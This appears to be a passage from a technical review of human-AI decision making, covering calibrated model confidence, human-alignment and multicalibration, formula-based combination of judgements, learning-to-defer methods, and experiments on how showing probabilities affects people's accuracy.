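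This can happen at a hypothetical bank whose model uses applicants' financial records but has no data on whether they have a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the applicant doesn't. The loan officer does know, and feels confident about applicants who have one. A guarantor is a good sign among applicants with weak records. Applicants with strong records don't normally need one, so the few who bring one often know of financial trouble ahead.

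| Applicants who repay | Model's estimate is 40% | Model's estimate is 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor, officer doubtful | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45 of 100 |
| Guarantor, officer confident | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 55 of 100 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the officer's confidence is informative: 55% of the applicants with a guarantor, whom she feels confident about, repay, compared with 45% of the others. The best policy is to approve applicants with a guarantor when the model gives them a 40% chance of repaying and refuse them when it gives 60%, and to do the opposite for those without one. That gets 150 of the 200 decisions right. But an officer who approves an applicant with a guarantor at 40% is unlikely to refuse one at 60%. Her best monotone policy, meaning one in which a higher estimate never turns an approval into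 a refusal, is to approve everyone except applicants without a guarantor at 40%. That gets 140 right.

The 150-point policy is arguably rational for an officer who knows the whole table. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that a person who combines all the information optimally can never do worse with a model's advice than without it. Both this result and the theorem by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez can be true, because the optimal person already knows how the model's estimates relate to her own judgement. A real officer would have to discover that relationship from outcomes, and the rule she was looking for would seem contradictory every time she applied it. Their theorem is therefore most relevant to people who get few outcomes to learn from.

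### Human-alignment

The property that removes this conflict is human-alignment. A model's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if the true chance of a positive outcome never falls when either confidence rises and the other stays the same or rises too. The general definition allows small violations, up to a tolerance $\alpha$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid b', h') - P(Y=1 \mid b'', h'') \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } b' \le b'' \text{ and } h' \le h''$$

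This condition must hold after setting aside at most a share $\alpha/2$ of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. The bank in the example violates it badly, because when the model's estimate is 60%, the repayment rate drops from 80% in cases where the person is doubtful to 40% where the person is confident.

With perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always as good as the best policy of any kind, and one still comes close when alignment is approximate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez derive a bound on the gap. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bound is $2.5\,\alpha$, so with a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.02$, the best monotone policy is at most five percentage points less accurate than the best policy overall.

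The guarantee is only that a good monotone policy exists, and the officer still has to find it. Alignment also doesn't ensure that the model is useful to her. A model that gives every applicant the same 50% is perfectly aligned with any officer whose own confidence is informative, but it adds nothing to what she knows. Like calibration, alignment helps only if the estimates also carry information about individual cases.

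A developer can achieve alignment with multicalibration, a method from fairness research that calibrates a model separately within many groups of cases. Here the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. In the example, when the officer is doubtful, the bank would replace the model's 60% with 80% and its 40% with 10%. When she is confident, the bank would replace the 60% with 40% and the 40% with 70%. Approving everyone above 50% then gets 150 decisions right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that, in general, multicalibration to within $\alpha/2$ is sufficient for alignment to within $\alpha$.

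The officer has to state her confidence before she sees the model's estimate, and the bank needs past cases with her stated confidence and the true outcome. In the simplest version, the bank sorts the cases at each confidence level into equal-sized bins by the model's score, then replaces the score with the share of positive outcomes in the bin. The number of past cases that guarantees a tolerance of $\alpha$ grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many cases. The bank needs even more if she seldom uses some confidence levels. If its officers mean different things by "confident", the bank would presumably have to repeat this for each of them.

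Perfect multicalibration also leaves the officer with only the trivial task of following the estimate. If an outcome given an 80% probability occurs 80% of the time at every level of her confidence, the estimate already accounts for her opinion, and she can't improve on it. In effect, the bank has combined the two judgements by formula.

### A test on recorded decisions

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on an existing dataset in which people judged a painting's art period, whether a comment was sarcastic, which city a photo showed, and whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants stated their confidence before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. To keep conditions comparable, the researchers limited the analysis to 15,063 predictions by 471 US participants who had all been told that the advice was 80% accurate.

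The participants' confidence rose with the classifier's, whatever level they had started from, which supports the assumption that people respond monotonically to a model's confidence. The cities task had only one violation of alignment and was the only task where participants with advice beat the classifier on AUC. AUC measures how well confidence separates positive outcomes from negative ones (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). The other three tasks had more violations, and the classifier alone did better.

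That pattern fits the theory, but four tasks are too few to establish it, and the degree of misalignment did not predict how far people fell short of the classifier. The income task had by far the worst alignment, with an average violation about 20 times that in the art task. Yet participants with advice scored 79.9% on the income task, almost the same as the classifier's 80.0%. In the art task, they scored 82.0% and the classifier 86.7%.

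The tasks also differ in many ways besides alignment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that they couldn't show an improvement from alignment within a single task, and ask readers to treat the conclusions with caution. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) later studied the question in an experiment with people.

### Combining the judgements by formula

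If people struggle to weigh a model's confidence against their own, a formula can do it for them. A formula can also make a team's error within a group smaller than either party's, which Donahue and colleagues rule out by assuming that the team's error always lies between the two. Suppose an officer estimates that an applicant can repay $500 a month, the model estimates $700, and the truth is $600. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct amount, although each was off by $100.

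Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a formula for combining a person's and a model's classifications. They assume that each has a hidden score for every possible label, and that these scores are random but higher on average for the true label. The model's scores appear as a probability for every label, while the person gives only one label and rates her confidence as low, medium or high. From cases with known answers, the method estimates how well each classifies, how the person's ratings relate to her hidden scores, and how strongly her scores correlate with the model's. It then calculates the most probable label for a new case.

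The correlation matters because judges who tend to make the same mistakes give less information together. Let $a_H$ and $a_M$ stand for how strongly the person's and the model's scores favour the right label, $\sigma$ for the amount of noise in the scores, and $\rho$ for their correlation. The accuracy of the pair then rises with

$$r_{HM} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\, a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

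If the two judges are equally good, this simplifies to $(a/\sigma)\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$, where $a/\sigma$ is the strength of one judge alone. Adding a second judge raises that strength by 41% if the correlation $\rho$ is zero, by 20% if $\rho$ is 0.4 and by only 8% if $\rho$ is 0.7.

Correlation between errors also changes the probability that the team should report for a single case. In the earlier example, an officer gave an applicant a 60% chance of repaying and the model gave 80%. The combined figure of 86% assumed independent errors. In a version of the theoretical model with two outcomes and two equally good judges, the combined log odds are the sum of the judges' log odds divided by $1+\rho$. If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.4, the combined probability is about 78%, which is lower than the model's own estimate. The officer looked at much the same evidence and was less impressed, so the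 evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the model's estimate implies.

If the judges differ in skill, the weaker one may add nothing. When $\rho = a_H/a_M$, the formula makes the pair exactly as good as the model alone, so a person with 40% of the model's strength adds nothing at a correlation of 0.4. Above that correlation, she improves the result again because the formula gives her opinion a negative weight. If the same misleading payslip inflated both their scores, hers mostly measures how misleading it is, and the formula subtracts that from the model's score.

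Steyvers and colleagues tested the method on 4,800 images with varying amounts of added noise, using image-recognition networks that were standard at the time. The scores of a person and a network correlated at around 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A person paired with a network was more accurate than two people or two networks, especially when the images were noisy. But a person paired with AlexNet, a weak network, was not always more accurate than two people.

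They use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a model together beat both two people and two models, not just one person and one model. This is the right comparison for a bank that could spend the officer's salary on a second model. Their theoretical predictions use correlations of 0.33 between a person and a model, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between models. With those values, adding a person to a model helps more than adding a second model only if the person's strength is at least about 72% of the first model's. Adding a model to a person helps more than adding a second person only if the model's strength is at least about 79% of the first person's.

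With known parameters and optimal weights, a combination can never do worse than the better of its two members. When a real combination does worse, either the weights are wrong because nobody knows the parameters exactly, or a person did the combining and didn't follow the formula. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the theoretical analysis by Steyvers and colleagues assumes the parameters are known. It uses data on predictions by people and language models to study how uncertainty about the parameters can make complementarity harder to achieve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* examines how people combine a model's advice with their own knowledge, particularly when they treat the two as independent. An officer who does that would estimate 86% for the applicant above, when the correct figure is 78%.

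*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) combines the judgements of people and language models using a simpler formula with fewer parameters, and presents it as an alternative to the computationally expensive Bayesian method. It gives two conditions for complementarity: each party must be more accurate when it is more confident, and the parties must make different errors. Omar is more accurate when he is more confident, but his errors overlap too much with the model's for the bank's simple handover to work.

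### Choosing who decides

Deferral avoids combining judgements, but a simple confidence threshold doesn't account for who receives the deferred cases. Any threshold between 65% and 90% would defer the same 40 applications, whether they went to Dana or Omar. The bank would get two more decisions right if they went to Dana, but four fewer if they went to Omar.

Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced, corrects this by also predicting the person's errors. The system learns from her past decisions and passes on case $x$ only if

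$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) > P(\text{model is right} \mid x)$$

With accurate estimates, the system would pass the 40 unsure cases to Dana, who is right on 70% of them compared with the system's 65%. It would pass none of them to Omar, who is right on 55%, and the bank would keep its score of 80. If the system could recognise the eight applications that Omar feels sure about, it would pass only those to him.

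Training such a system is harder than the rule suggests. Algorithms can't easily minimise the number of wrong decisions directly, so developers have them minimise a smoother function instead. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a study of prediction sets that a person proposes and a model refines, recounts that standard training functions can fail to produce the best deferral policy. Mozannar and Sontag proposed one that does. Verma and Nalisnick then found that the probabilities from this approach were poorly calibrated, and instead trained a separate estimator for each possible answer and another for whether the expert would be right.

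The deferral rule can be wrong about whether the human or the model is better. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* warns that a badly fitted rule can undermine the whole system, and proposes a rule that can output "defer", "don't defer" or, when uncertain, both.

Estimating a person's errors also takes a lot of data. Many methods need every expert's decision on every training case, but an expert can handle only a limited number of cases a day. Researchers often test on simplistic simulated experts because of the high cost of expert predictions, according to Alves, Leitão and colleagues in *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*.

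Distribution shift causes a further problem, because the system learns from past data how often the model and the person are each right. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should therefore use more than one deferral rule, and they propose two methods that choose between rules based on estimates of epistemic uncertainty. A thesis summary with the same title (Pearson, 2024) describes how two such methods work.

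One method checks whether a new case resembles past ones. For each possible answer, such as "fraud" or "legitimate", it estimates how densely past cases with that answer cluster around the new case. The prediction set includes only the answers whose density is above a threshold. If the set is empty, the case resembles neither past frauds nor past legitimate applications, and the system sends it to a person without relying on learned estimates of whether the person or the model would do better. The system handles all other cases with ordinary learning to defer.

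The other method adjusts its estimates gradually instead of using a cut-off. As cases become less familiar, it moves the model's probabilities towards an even split and its estimate of each expert's accuracy towards that expert's past average. Both methods also keep each person's number of cases within a limit and can treat some mistakes as worse than others.

Pearson tested them in 2024 on synthetic applications for bank accounts, with simulated fraud analysts. A separate model had already flagged suspicious applications, of which about 12% were fraudulent. A missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a rejected legitimate customer. Pearson added random noise to a fifth of the test cases to imitate distribution shift. The table gives the average cost of mistakes per 100 cases when five analysts handled 40% of the cases.

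| Deferral method | Noise in numerical features only | Low noise in all features | High noise in all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density check, then learning to defer | 5.06 | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| Learning to defer with gradual adjustment | 4.93 | 5.17 | 5.48 |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 5.07 | 5.55 | 5.89 |
| Deferring unfamiliar cases only | 5.36 | 5.39 | 5.75 |
| Deferring random cases | 5.25 | 5.70 | 6.08 |

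With high noise, the density check reduced the cost by 18% compared with ordinary learning to defer. With noise in numerical features only, the difference was 0.01, far smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Across a larger set of scenarios, ordinary learning to defer usually beat deferring only unfamiliar cases when noise was lower and analysts had time for at least 40% of cases. With more noise, deferring only unfamiliar cases usually did better. This is good evidence for switching between rules, at least in the simulation.

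Random noise is probably easier to detect than many real shifts, though. It scatters cases into areas with little training data, which a density check is designed to detect. In a recession, applicants could have the same income and savings as before but repay less often. The check would miss this change because their applications would still resemble the training data. It would also miss a fraudster who copies legitimate applications.

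A formula also generates the analysts' mistakes. Pearson set each simulated analyst's overall error rates and made the chance of error on a case depend on its features and the flagging model's score. Sending unfamiliar cases to the simulated analysts helps partly because they do better than the model on those cases. Testing whether real analysts would also do better requires an experiment with them.

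Researchers can avoid inventing the mistakes by using recorded human labels, as Steyvers and colleagues did. These are real judgements, but people made them without the system being evaluated. Dana got 28 of the 40 unsure applications right while working through all 100. If the bank starts sending her only those 40, she will know that the model had trouble with them. She may take more care, or she may tire of hard cases and lose her sense of what an ordinary application looks like. Researchers can't tell which from recorded labels, and a small change would matter. Two more mistakes would cancel the gain from involving her, and a third would make the team worse than the model alone.

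## Experiments that show people a probability

Unlike recorded labels, an experiment can show how Dana would respond to a model's confidence. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which 72 online workers guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year.

Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each characteristic earned over $50,000. They practised on 20 cases and then decided 40 more. Each time, they guessed whether the person earned over $50,000, chose whether to submit their own answer or a decision-tree model's, and then learned the right answer (outcome feedback). Half of them saw the model's confidence, phrased as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. In each half, some participants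 had to choose without seeing the model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues report that the model's confidence matched its accuracy well. They took equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more low-confidence cases than in a random sample. On these cases the model was right 75% of the time, compared with 84% in ordinary testing, and people alone were right 65% of the time.

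Participants who weren't shown the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who were shown it switched much more often when the confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same among participants who couldn't see the model's answer. The paper calls this trust calibration, although the experiment measured reliance.

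The final answers, however, were not significantly more accurate. The participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level and tended to make mistakes on the same cases. When they rejected a low-confidence prediction, their own answer was no better on average. Following the model was a good idea when its confidence was high, but most participants had already reached the same answer, so they had little to gain.

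Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of showing confidence on accuracy, either in their main experiment or in a smaller one that included explanations. Papantonis and Belle later cited this work as evidence that showing confidence improves joint accuracy more than explanations do, which the results do not support.

### Confidence compared with explanations

The smaller experiment had nine new participants, who saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's answer. Such a chart could in principle help people notice a doubtful prediction, because no bar would stand out. Zhang and colleagues compared this group with nine people who had seen the model's confidence and nine who had seen only its prediction. Like the prediction-only group, the explanation group switched about equally often whether or not the model was confident. Accuracy did not differ significantly,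 but groups of nine are too small to rule out a useful effect.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a much larger comparison, with 1,626 online workers. They had noticed that when earlier studies reported a benefit from explanations, the model alone was usually more accurate than the team, so they chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The model was RoBERTa, an early language model, which the researchers had trained for each task. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions.

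Every assisted group saw the model's answer and its confidence, which the researchers had recalibrated for the reviews because RoBERTa's probabilities were poorly calibrated. Some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted text supporting either the model's answer or its two most likely answers. A third version highlighted text for the second answer only when the model's confidence was low. The researchers wrote some of the explanations themselves to test whether better ones would help.

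All the assisted groups were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations to the model's confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, people who saw the model's confidence 89%, and people who also saw an explanation supporting the model's answer 88%. With about 100 people in each group, these explanations are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point. On beer reviews and law school questions, they made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which suggests that their main effect was to make people agree with the model.

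The model was more accurate when its confidence was higher, making one mistake on the 25 beer reviews with the highest confidence and seven on the other 25. A participant who followed the model on the first 25 and used her own judgement on the rest, with her usual accuracy of 82%, would have scored about 89%, the same as the real team. Participants may have used some other strategy, but the calculation shows how a probability could allow this improvement.

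The model's mistakes on the book reviews were split between high and low confidence in exactly the same way, yet people with its advice were only about 2% more accurate, in relative terms, than people alone. Bansal and colleagues found that the book task had fewer questions that people struggled with and the model got right, so an equally informative probability helped people less.

This experiment can't show how much of the seven-point gain on beer reviews came from the model's confidence, because no group saw the model's answer without it. The answer alone could account for most of the gain. Bansal and colleagues deliberately left out an answer-only group to test explanations against the strongest simple alternative. Their experiment is good evidence that these explanations add little accuracy once people can see a calibrated probability.

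### Accuracy and understanding

Papantonis and Belle did include a group that saw only predictions. They raised the income threshold in the census task to $100,000 and selected 56 cases in four equal sets, according to whether people were usually confident and whether the model was. Each of the 112 participants practiced on 12 cases with outcome feedback, then decided 16 cases without it, four from each set. Each successive group received more help, and they compared each group's final accuracy with the model's 75% and with the accuracy of the group's own first answers.

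| What participants saw | Significantly better than the model? | Significantly better than their own first answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | No | Yes |
| Prediction and confidence | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus how often each type of prediction was right | Yes | No |
| All of the above, plus explanations | Yes | No |

Only the group shown the prediction and confidence passed both tests, so confidence seems to have been enough for good accuracy. But the two groups given more information happened to do better before receiving any help, so they had less room to improve. The tests also don't compare the groups directly. With about 28 people per group, a result can be significant in one group and not in another even if the help was equally useful to both.

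Accuracy improved most consistently when the participant was unsure and the model was confident, and this improvement was significant in every group except the third. When the participant was confident and the model wasn't, the model's help made almost no difference. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly, but the decline was significant only among people who saw explanations. These patterns make sense if people mainly look for help when they feel they need it.

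In the third group, participants knew that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted an income below $100,000 and 59% of the time when it predicted one above. This seems to have changed how they used the model's confidence. When they were unsure and disagreed with a confident prediction, they switched to the model's answer 89% of the time if it was "below" and 41% of the time if it was "above". People who saw only the confidence switched 60% and 57% of the time. There were too few disagreements to test these differences properly, but they suggest that some people will discount a high probability if they know that the model is often wrong about that type of answer.

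Explanations had a clearer benefit for understanding. At the end, participants answered nine questions about how the model worked. Nobody in the first three groups correctly identified the fact that had influenced it most in a particular case, while 64% of those who had seen explanations did. Participants who had seen explanations were also better at predicting the model's answers and at identifying changes to a person's profile that would alter them. They were not significantly better at detecting its mistakes, which would help them decide when to overrule it. A bank might still want its officers to understand the model so that they can explain a refusal to an applicant, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that explanations would make their decisions more accurate.

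### A gain from the estimate itself

The clearest evidence that a probability can improve accuracy comes from Marusich and colleagues. In their first experiment, published in 2023, 445 online participants decided whether someone had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course. Each participant did one of these tasks with either no help, a random forest's prediction, or the prediction and a picture of its probability. They completed eight practice trials and then 40 more, with outcome feedback after each. The model was right on 88% of the income cases, 76% of the credit cases and 82% of the student cases.

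People who saw the prediction were more accurate than people without help, and those who also saw its probability were more accurate still. The gain from adding the probability was only just significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons) and, judging by the test statistics, about a quarter as large as the gain from the prediction alone. Seeing the probability didn't make people significantly slower, so they don't seem to have gained accuracy just by spending longer on each case. The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance, which makes it less likely that they chose this comparison after seeing the results.

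Only seven of the 148 people who saw the probability beat the model, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the prediction. These numbers are too small to establish that the probability helped people beat the model. The evidence therefore supports better human augmentation but not complementarity.

A second experiment, with 600 new participants, compared four ways of displaying the estimate. Participants saw either a single probability or the whole range of probabilities from the altered copies of each case, shown with either a needle on a scale or a plot made of dots. Marusich and colleagues expected the range to help more, especially with the dots, but found no significant difference in accuracy between a single probability and a range, or between the two displays. They conclude that the benefit doesn't depend much on the format. However, every participant saw some uncertainty estimate,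 so the experiment doesn't independently confirm that seeing one is better than seeing none.

The researchers checked their estimates against the true outcomes by computing a Brier score for the altered copies of each case. They found that low scores went with correct predictions and high scores with wrong ones. This is almost guaranteed for a yes-or-no question, because the squared error is below 0.25 whenever the model gives the right answer a probability of more than half, and above 0.25 whenever it gives less. Even a badly overconfident model that gave 99% to every prediction would show this pattern.

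Comparing average Brier scores is more informative. Marusich and colleagues also used the score to choose between methods, and they used the random forest alone because it gave better estimates than an ensemble of three different models. A bank could make the same choice using past loans, but it couldn't check the estimate for each new application. The experiment therefore tests good estimates rather than a method that a bank could deploy.

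### When overconfident advice helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating the confidence of advice could make people more accurate, even though it made the confidence estimates less accurate. Each participant answered 32 questions in one of the four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later analysed. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a mark on the same scale, and could then move their own mark.

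The "AI" in this experiment was the average answer of earlier participants, whose confidence was roughly calibrated (ECE 0.074). The researchers first recorded how people responded to the unexaggerated advice.

| Task | People alone | People with the advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
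| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The advice helped in every task, but people would have done better still by copying it every time. They changed their response in only about half of the cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained neural networks to predict whether someone would respond to advice and how far they would move. They then used these predictions to find the best way of changing the stated confidence. If $p$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the new confidence $q$ satisfies

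$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at least zero. For example, if both are 1, a confidence of 60% becomes about 80%, and 90% becomes about 96%. The recommended answer never changes, and with a positive $\alpha$ the cases stay in the same order of confidence.

In the main test, 50 new US participants per task received either the original or the exaggerated advice. Accuracy was higher with the exaggerated advice on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then tried the same formula on 50 British participants for each of two tasks. Exaggeration improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. With the US and British data combined, the improvement was statistically significant.

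A simple explanation for this gain is that people gave good advice too little weight and the exaggeration made them give it more. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggeration improved accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but by only 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. If the advice had been worse than people's own judgement, pushing them towards it would presumably have lowered their accuracy. Human-alignment, a theory that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez developed partly to account for results of this kind, can't explain the gain, because alignment depends on the order of the model's confidence levels and this formula preserves that order.

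The participants also weren't told which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that answers marked 96% were right less often than that. A loan officer who learned the outcomes might start to discount the model's probabilities, including the ones she should follow. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. Their result shows that people don't automatically give a calibrated probability the right weight, but it isn't evidence that an organisation should replace calibrated probabilities with exaggerated ones.

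*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) tested calibrated and uncalibrated confidence with members of the public, in tasks that included cancer screening. Calibrated confidence did not significantly improve reliance compared with uncalibrated confidence. The paper suggests that calibration may still help because it lets designers state the estimate as a frequency, such as "right in 8 out of 10 similar cases". This format may have helped people adjust their reliance and made them less inclined to stick to their first opinion. Zhang and colleagues used a similar format, and their participants responded to differences in confidence.

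Participants in cancer screening also tended to prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer, which complicates the idea of appropriate reliance. Someone who rejects a prediction of "healthy" with 80% confidence may understand the probability and consider a 20% risk of cancer too high. An experimenter who counts only right and wrong answers would record many of these choices as under-reliance. People who said they were more familiar with statistics may also have been more likely to switch to the model's answer, so users who see the same display may rely on the model to different degrees.

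### Changing alignment within one task

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez could not isolate the effect of human-alignment using recorded decisions. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment that varies alignment within a single card game. The researchers recruited 703 people online, 302 of whom only supplied data for adjusting the model.

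In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. She guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated how confident she was that it was red. She then saw the model's probability that the card was red and could revise both answers. She gained a point if her final guess was correct, lost one if it was wrong, and learned the result after each round.

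The model was designed to be calibrated. For example, it might give a 62% probability of red for both a pile with 46 red cards out of 65 and a pile with 34, because the two piles average 40 red cards. The participant could improve on the model's estimate by using her own cards to work out which kind of pile she had.

The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. In the least aligned group, the sample was biased toward black cards when the pile had more red than the model's estimate implied, and toward red cards when it had less. Participants in this group therefore tended to be less confident of red in the piles where red was more likely. A second group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw a fair sample.

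The paper measured how often people chose the pile's majority colour, which is the best guess. When participants first guessed the minority colour, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Yet the least aligned group saw the estimates with the lowest calibration error (0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090). This is strong evidence that calibration error alone doesn't determine how useful an estimate is to people.

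But biasing the cards did more than change alignment. In the least aligned group, it also made the participants' evidence resemble the model's estimate, so the two differed less often and people had fewer chances to notice a mistake. According to the theory, misalignment lowers the best score that anyone can reach with a monotone policy. That score was almost the same in every group, so the large difference in actual performance must have had another cause, at least in part.

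A fourth group, which provides a cleaner test, saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the model's probabilities with multicalibration. This reduced the worst violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12. Participants in the fourth group chose the best colour about two percentage points more often than those shown the original probabilities, both when their first guess had been right (strong evidence) and when it had been wrong (weak evidence).

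The two-point gain is modest for an adjustment that needed data from 302 people, 42 of whom the researchers excluded for poor performance on attention checks. The adjustment removed only part of the misalignment, and the paper suggests that more data or finer confidence levels could increase the gain. Still, the experiment supports the idea that a developer can make a model's confidence more useful by taking the person's confidence into account.

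### Effects on people's own confidence

Advice can change people's confidence as well as their decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants given a model's predictions were slightly more confident on average than participants without help. Explanations did not raise their confidence further. The increase came from receiving predictions, not from seeing a probability.

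Vodrahalli and colleagues recorded people's confidence before and after they saw the advice, which shows more directly how the model's confidence affects theirs. Confident advice that agreed with people's first answer tended to make them more confident in it, whether or not it was right, and confident advice that disagreed tended to make them less confident.

People can reasonably revise their confidence after seeing a model's estimate, because a good model's estimate is evidence, but they can also revise it too much. To tell whether people revise by the right amount, researchers have to compare participants' final confidence with how often they are right.

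The exaggerated advice increased participants' confidence in correct answers, but this is weak evidence that they became better at knowing when they were right. The score added confidence in right answers and subtracted confidence in wrong ones, so someone who is right most of the time can raise it by being more confident in every answer.

Marusich and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each decision. The ratings tracked accuracy most closely in the group that saw the model's probability, less closely in the group that saw only its predictions, and least closely in the group that had no help. People who saw the probability may have become better at judging their own decisions. But they could also have produced this result by copying the model's answer and giving a high rating whenever its probability was high. The experiment can't distinguish between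 these explanations because participants rated their confidence only after seeing the advice.

Whether people give their own estimate before seeing the advice also matters when an organisation combines the two judgements by formula. Suppose the officer moves from 60% to 72% after seeing the model's 80%. If the bank puts 72% and 80% into a formula designed for independent opinions, the result counts the model's evidence twice. The bank needs the 60% she stated beforehand.

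Even people's first confidence estimate could change if they gradually adopted the model's way of judging cases. There was little sign of this in the card game. Participants' first confidence stayed close to the share of red cards they had seen, with no noticeable difference between the groups. However, card players can count the cards, while an officer judging an applicant has no such number to rely on, so her first opinion may be easier to influence.

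### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they often compared different things.

| Experiment | Difference between groups | People per group | Feedback after each main decision | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Confidence shown or hidden | 36 | Yes | No significant difference |
| Bansal and colleagues | Explanations added to confidence | About 100 per task | Yes | No significant difference |
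| Marusich and colleagues, first experiment | Probability added to prediction | About 50 per task | Yes | Small gain |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, US test | Confidence exaggerated or unchanged | About 25 per task | No | Gain on nearly all tasks |
| *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, fourth group | Probabilities adjusted for alignment or unchanged | About 90 | Yes | Gain of about two points |

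Only Zhang and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues directly tested what a probability adds to a prediction. Marusich and colleagues found a gain and Zhang and colleagues did not detect one, but the number of participants could explain the difference. The gain was small relative to how much participants varied. With 36 people per group, Zhang and colleagues would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size, so their result is compatible with either no benefit or a small one.

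Poor calibration is a less convincing explanation. Marusich and colleagues suggest that results in the literature may conflict partly because some studies used estimates without checking their calibration. But Zhang and colleagues say they checked theirs, though they don't report a score.

Studies without a prediction-only group can make a probability look more useful than it is. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people to answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Everyone answered alone, then with an AI suggestion, then with one of six kinds of additional support. The 18 people who received confidence levels became significantly more accurate. But no group answered a third time with only the suggestion, so some of the improvement could have come from the suggestion or from more time to think.

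When the model is clearly more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more often will tend to raise accuracy, even if they get no better at recognising its mistakes. This probably explains why exaggerated advice succeeded, and it may have contributed to the gain that Marusich and colleagues found. When people and the model are about equally accurate, a probability improves decisions only if it helps people identify the cases where their own judgement is better, as it may have done for the beer reviews.

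The choice of cases can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of cases from each confidence level, while Papantonis and Belle left out cases where the model's confidence was between 65% and 80%. Both choices make differences in confidence easier to study, but they make it hard to predict the benefit of showing confidence at a bank where, say, nine in ten predictions have a confidence above 90%.

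Outcome feedback could matter too, because it lets people learn how often a model's 80% predictions turn out to be right. None of these experiments compared people with and without feedback, so they can't show how much it contributed.

Finally, the experiments differ in what participants knew that the model didn't. Participants in the experiments by Marusich and colleagues had the same information as the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some of their participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most important fact, from one version of the model. That version was still almost as accurate (83% instead of 84%), and the participants' extra knowledge did not significantly change how often they switched to its answer. In the card game, participants saw 21 cards, while the model's estimate was about as informative as seeing 13. An officer who has spoken to an applicant's employer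 may have a similar advantage, but an experiment can't measure it if she is given only the columns in the model's dataset.

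## Experiments with prediction sets

Most of the experiments so far asked people to choose between two answers, where the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. But a doctor diagnosing a rash from a photograph has to choose among dozens of conditions, and a prediction of "eczema, 50%" doesn't show which other conditions are likely. A prediction set might list eczema and psoriasis, which gives her specific alternatives to consider, and the length of the list is also an uncertainty estimate.

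### How conformal prediction builds a set

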